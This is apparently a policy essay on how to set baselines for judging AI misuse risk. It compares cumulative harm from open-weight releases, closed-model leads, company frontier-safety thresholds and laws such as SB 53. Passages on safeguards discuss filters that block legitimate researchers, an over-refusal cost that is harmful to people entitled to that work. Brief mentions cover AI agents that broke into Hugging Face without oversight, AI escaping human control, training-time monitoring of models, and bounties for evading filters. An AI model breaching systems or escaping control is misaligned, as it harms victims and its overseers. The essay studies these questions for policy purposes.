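Suppose that each new open model raises expected harm by 5 percent over the models already available, and that everyone considers 5 percent acceptable. After ten releases, expected harm has grown by a factor of:

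**1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63**

That is a rise of 63 percent, even though every release passed. Fifteen releases would more than double the harm. If we start from GovAI's figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime, ten releases would add about $314 billion a year.

A common objection to judging each open release against the previous one is that small increases in risk can accumulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice "a slippery slope". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep", and GovAI compares the process to slowly boiling a frog. Even Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. In *Marginal risk is BS*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger adds that a developer can make each increase look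 acceptable by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Increases from different developers also add up. In Krueger's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, for a total of about 10 percent. At that rate, the risk would more than triple within a year.

The arithmetic applies only to releases that go beyond earlier ones. Ten models that match each other add far less than 63 percent, because attackers already have the first. A commenter on Krueger's essay made a similar point about AI systems escaping human control. In the commenter's hypothetical example, a third reckless developer raises the chance of disaster only from 86.4 to 89.3 percent, because the first developer created most of the danger. Krueger agreed that dividing the total risk by the number of developers had been too simple.

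Even a model that only matches its rivals can add some harm. According to GovAI, misuse would stay the same after a company lowered its safeguards to a competitor's level only if criminals knew about the competitor's riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Someone who has never heard of GLM-5.3, or can't set it up, might still misuse a well-known chatbot that had dropped its filters.

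### A fixed date or a cumulative limit

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before capable AI, such as 2023, as some company rules do. Developers would then count each release together with everything that came before it. If the limit were 20 percent above the 2023 level, the fourth 5 percent increase would exceed it by bringing the total to 22 percent.

A fixed date also makes AI's effect easier to detect. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. By the formula used earlier for that trial, detecting a 5 percent increase in this rate would take about 100,000 people in each group, and detecting a 63 percent increase about 800. A large trial might therefore measure the combined effect of the individual steps, even though no developer could run one large enough to measure each step separately.

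The Frontier Model Forum gives two arguments against a fixed baseline date. A fixed date could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline is also a poor guide to how much harm blocking one release would prevent. In the example, blocking the fourth model prevents only the last increase in harm, because the first three models are already public. The fourth developer would bear the whole restriction for a total increase that the other developers mostly caused.

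A cumulative limit shared by all developers would restrain the early releases too. Krueger mentions a related idea, a permitted rate of increase for a single developer, but hasn't seen anyone propose it. A shared limit would be hard to divide. Giving each release whatever remained of the limit would reward companies for rushing, and a developer in a country that ignored the limit could use it all up. Someone would also have to measure the total across all developers, which seems a long way off when, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use inconsistent baselines.

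Developers probably need both baselines. Comparing with a fixed date such as 2023 shows whether the total has become too high, and a company that looks only at today's models will never notice the 63 percent. Comparing with today's models shows how much a particular safeguard would avert, which helps a company avoid keeping a filter that no longer prevents anything. For an open release, the total should matter more, because the addition is permanent.

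If the total becomes too high, there are remedies besides restricting models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that model safeguards are one of many defences, which also include those of cybersecurity firms, social media platforms and suppliers of biological materials. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

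### What a lead of six months is worth

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. The gap also depends on when companies choose to release their models. Abdullahi reported in August that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters to complete safety work (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

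Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such progress leaves little point in debating limits on closed models. If open models soon offer the same help, a closed model's safeguard does only buy time. But the time can be valuable:

**Averted harm = harm the safeguard prevents per month × months until open models catch up**

On Anterola and colleagues' figures, filters would prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year, or about $2.4 billion a month. The next table also shows what would happen if defenders used the lead to repair software and so reduced by 10 percent the $67.9 billion of harm that attackers add each year once open models have caught up. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the other inputs are rough assumptions.

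| Situation | Averted during the lead | Averted in the next two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of one month, no time to prepare | $2.4 billion | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| Lead of 6.5 months, defenders don't use it | $15.5 billion | $0 | $15.5 billion |
| Lead of 6.5 months, defenders cut later harm by 10% | $15.5 billion | $13.6 billion | $29.1 billion |

The time before open models catch up is therefore most valuable when a model has a new harmful ability and defenders can act quickly, as Anthropic's partners tried to do with early access to Mythos Preview. Once open models have the same ability, the filter prevents much less harm but blocks as many legitimate users as before, so the developer has good reason to relax it.

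By then, however, the newest closed models will be better too. On AISI's trend, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open models follow that trend but stay 6.5 months behind, attackers who use them are limited to tasks about 38% as long as those the newest closed models can complete. Safeguards on the newest models can then keep averting harm for as long as the gap lasts, even though they delay access to any particular ability by only a few months.

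Open models that catch up with a closed model may also cause more harm than it would have, because their lower prices could lead to more attempted attacks. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

### Whether the gap is the same in biology

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and there is less evidence on biology. In 2025, the worst-case version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's release, which suggests a gap of about that length between open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other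 leading open models did comparably well.

In 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cited a SaferAI evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful purposes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

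So the gap on written and computer-based biology tests is probably also a matter of months. Developers may find it hard to widen that gap by withholding knowledge from open models. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect on its scores. But no study has measured the gap in how much models help people in a laboratory. If most attackers fail because they lack practical skill, an open model that catches up on written tests may add little harm.

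The same lead may also be worth less in biology, because defences take longer to build. Suppose that a new ability, once attackers can use it, raises the chance of a catastrophic epidemic by 0.1 percentage points a year, or about 2 points over 20 years. Delaying access by six months would alone remove only 0.05 points. If governments used the six months to require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders, and this halved the risk afterwards, the screening would remove almost 1 more point.

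Six months is very little time to pass and enforce such a law, whereas a software company can often publish a fix within days. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* puts the expected damage from openly releasing models with strong biology skills at $100 billion a year or more, given today's weak biological defences. It suggests much better screening of orders as one way to lower the risk. Unlike a filter on a closed model, screening works regardless of which model an attacker used.

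## The baselines in company frameworks and in law

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework with capability thresholds, but they treat the baseline differently. For biological misuse, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. For cyber misuse, it sets thresholds by what the model can do, regardless of what attackers could already do. Google DeepMind looks for extra expected harm in both fields. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for hacking.

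### How the companies word their thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI still used its 2025 framework to classify its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

| Company and level | Biology | Cyber | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
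| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets | Biology: tools available in 2021. Cyber: none |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | None |
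| Google DeepMind, main level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause the same | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, lower level | Creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | None | No date given |
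| Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None | The best AI models of 2023 |

The wording of a threshold can change whether a model reaches it. A model that automates a kind of attack that free tools already automate could reach OpenAI's High level without adding any harm, and so stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues make this point when they classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as based on capability and Google DeepMind's as based on outcomes.

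OpenAI does use a baseline for cyber when deciding which fields to track. It tracks a field only if AI could make possible some severe harm that existing tools could not, and it again gives 2021 as an example date. But it doesn't have to repeat this comparison for each model. A cyber threshold could easily include the comparison. Amazon's, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

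Anthropic used to list cyber operations as an ability that might need a threshold, but said it wasn't clear where the threshold should be. It dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, without resolving this.

### Adjusting to a rival's release

OpenAI's framework also covers the case where another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may relax the safeguards it requires for its own models, but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

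OpenAI's biological threshold therefore has a fixed baseline, but the safeguards it triggers can weaken as rivals' safeguards do. The third condition offers little protection if the rival has hardly any safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective. The provision must then rely mostly on the first condition, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how much its model would add. That leaves the provision open to the objection that many small additions accumulate.

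Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one factor among several. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. Its framework doesn't attach OpenAI's three conditions to this judgement.

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk are mostly procedural. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic has committed to keep at least its current level of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, but it has made no such commitment for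 hacking.

### The baselines in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, is similar. Neither law requires particular filters or access rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

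| | Size of harm | Biology | Cyber | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Excludes information already public from sources other than AI models |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same figures | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |
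| EU code of practice | No fixed figure | Significantly lowers "barriers to entry" for attackers, or increases the impact they can achieve | The same, for large-scale and sophisticated attacks | Implied by the comparison, but no date |

The closest thing to a baseline in California's SB 53 is an exclusion for information available elsewhere. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information in a model's answer if people can find it "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Developers therefore can't use this clause to discount a risk because a rival's chatbot already gives the same information. The baseline still changes as more information becomes public every year.

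The clause compares information rather than what people can do, which is what uplift depends on. A model that repeats a textbook chapter would fall under the exclusion. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph probably wouldn't, even if every fact it used were in the textbook, because no public source offers that diagnosis in a similar form. How much the clause excludes will depend on how courts and regulators read "substantially similar". The clause matters less for hacking, where much of the danger comes from what a model does rather than what it tells someone.

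SB 53's cyber wording is also narrow because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people approved the break-ins and chose what to steal, so a developer could argue that the model had such oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no oversight, but the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

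Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses definitions like California's in separate compliance documents. The lack of a cyber threshold in its main policy therefore doesn't exempt it from the legal requirement to assess cyber risks.

### What a single-incident trigger misses

A law that counts only incidents above $1 billion can miss a much larger sum spread over many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the extra phishing AI brings costs $19.2 billion a year, but each successful attack costs only $10,000, far below the threshold. Even attacks on large companies cost only $4 million each. At most $250 million of the estimated $67.9 billion total, less than 0.4 percent, comes from kinds of attack that could cost $1 billion in a single incident.

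A prosecutor might be able to treat one coordinated campaign with thousands of victims as a single incident. It would be much harder to treat frauds by unrelated gangs that way just because they used the same model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company thresholds similarly leave open whether to count uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers or only uplift that lets one attacker do enormous damage.

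Some company thresholds cover this kind of harm. The Forum's list includes a Meta threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. OpenAI's High level for cyber is partly meant to catch models that increase the volume of existing attacks. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $67.9 billion a year, losses from added cybercrime would take about three years to reach $200 billion. OpenAI also tracks only harms that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy, which fits an epidemic better than a slow rise in fraud.

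A single-incident rule is practical because investigators can examine an incident and establish what a model contributed, whereas a legal duty based on AI's share of yearly fraud losses would depend on contested estimates. Fraud is also already a crime, and lawmakers may have wanted these laws to cover only disasters that older laws handle badly. That would be sensible, but it means a developer can't use the statutory trigger to compare the expected harm from hacking and biology.

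### Whether practice follows measured uplift

In biology, the companies tightened safeguards before the first large laboratory trial had produced a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's biological threshold. It had seen people write better plans with Claude, but it had no proof that they could carry them out. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. The trial later found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but Anthropic still launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked.

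Cyber restrictions followed stronger evidence, at least at Anthropic. The company limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 after tests showed how well it could attack software. But those tests measured the model's own ability, not how much more human attackers could do with it.

OpenAI has also taken precautions in cyber. By December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, much as it had said about High biological capabilities a year earlier. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released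 the model to the public two days later, with stronger protections.

Companies have used "cannot rule out" in both biology and cyber, so the difference isn't simply that they act on suspicion in biology and on proof in cyber. OpenAI could determine within weeks whether a model meets its cyber threshold, because that threshold depends only on what the model can do, which researchers can test on computers. For the biological High threshold, it would have to spend months or years learning what novices can do in a laboratory with and without AI. A precaution that starts as temporary can therefore last much longer in biology.

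### The safeguards now in place and what they cost

Anthropic's general models now "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore has some of the strictest cyber limits, even though it has no cyber threshold. But without a threshold it can relax those limits whenever it likes, while its written policy commits it to keeping the biological ones.

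OpenAI gives only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities (Fortune, 2026). For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. The company concedes that the limits will also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

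In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief "window" in which advanced AI can give them an advantage, before attackers get the same abilities. On that view, a slow approval process does more harm now than it would later. Vetting also favours organisations with security staff who can apply for access and use the tools.

In biology, Anthropic combines automated filters with exemptions for trusted users, protection against model theft, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has also built an automated system that searches for such weaknesses, and compared it with the outsiders who attacked its biological filters between April and September 2026. Such tests show whether the filters are hard to evade, but not how much harm they prevent. The main known drawback of the filters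 is that professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

The burden of safeguards against models that act on their own is easier to measure. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Customers don't experience these measures as refusals, so the measures burden legitimate users much less directly than filters do.

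Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach either threshold, but for different reasons. Defences against some chemical, biological and nuclear threats are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage, although the attackers it would help most probably couldn't steal it. State hackers might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but the company expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, which is close to an argument from net added harm.

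### Precaution or proof

The case for precaution depends on how much worse it is to block too little than to block too much. A company that blocks too much can loosen its filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Under OpenAI's framework, severe new risks may require significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put the burden of proof on developers, who should make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely.

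A rough calculation shows why this appeals to people who worry about pandemics. Suppose a strict biological filter costs $1 billion a year in lost research (an invented figure) and an epidemic would cost $13.8 trillion, the forecast loss from Covid-19. The filter would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of such an epidemic by just over 0.007 percentage points.

But the research the filter blocks may also protect people. Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent. If the blocked research would have reduced that chance to 0.99 percent, losing it would cancel the filter's benefit. Deaths that occur because a vaccine arrives too late are irreversible too. Precaution therefore doesn't automatically favour the stricter filter, although it does favour one that distinguishes vaccine research from dangerous work.

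"We cannot rule it out" is also a test that hardly any model could pass. If AI made no difference to novices, a trial like the one in 2025 would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 50 percent rise in their success. Ruling out a 20 percent rise would take about 6,700 per group. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, even the smaller trial would cost more than $30 million, and developers would have released newer models before it ended. A company that doesn't say in advance how large an effect it wants to rule out can keep a precaution indefinitely.

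Requiring proof of uplift before applying safeguards has the opposite problem. The 2025 trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, so a rule that waited for a statistically significant result could easily have let a model with that effect through. The rule is more reasonable for common cybercrime, where attacks happen every day and a developer can learn from the early ones. It's much less suitable for biology or attacks on a power grid, where the first clear evidence might come from a disaster.

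The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber and biological misuse are both relatively low-stakes as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is persuasive for phishing and many intrusions. In biology, it assumes that small attacks come before large ones and that someone notices them in time. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what someone has already learned from it. The argument fails for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them.

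The more a safeguard burdens the people it blocks, the stronger the evidence for it should also be. A company can justify a strict filter with fairly weak evidence of uplift if a virologist can get an exemption from it within a day, but it needs much stronger evidence if qualified researchers wait for months or never hear back. Faster and fairer vetting could therefore reduce the disagreement even before anyone runs a better trial.
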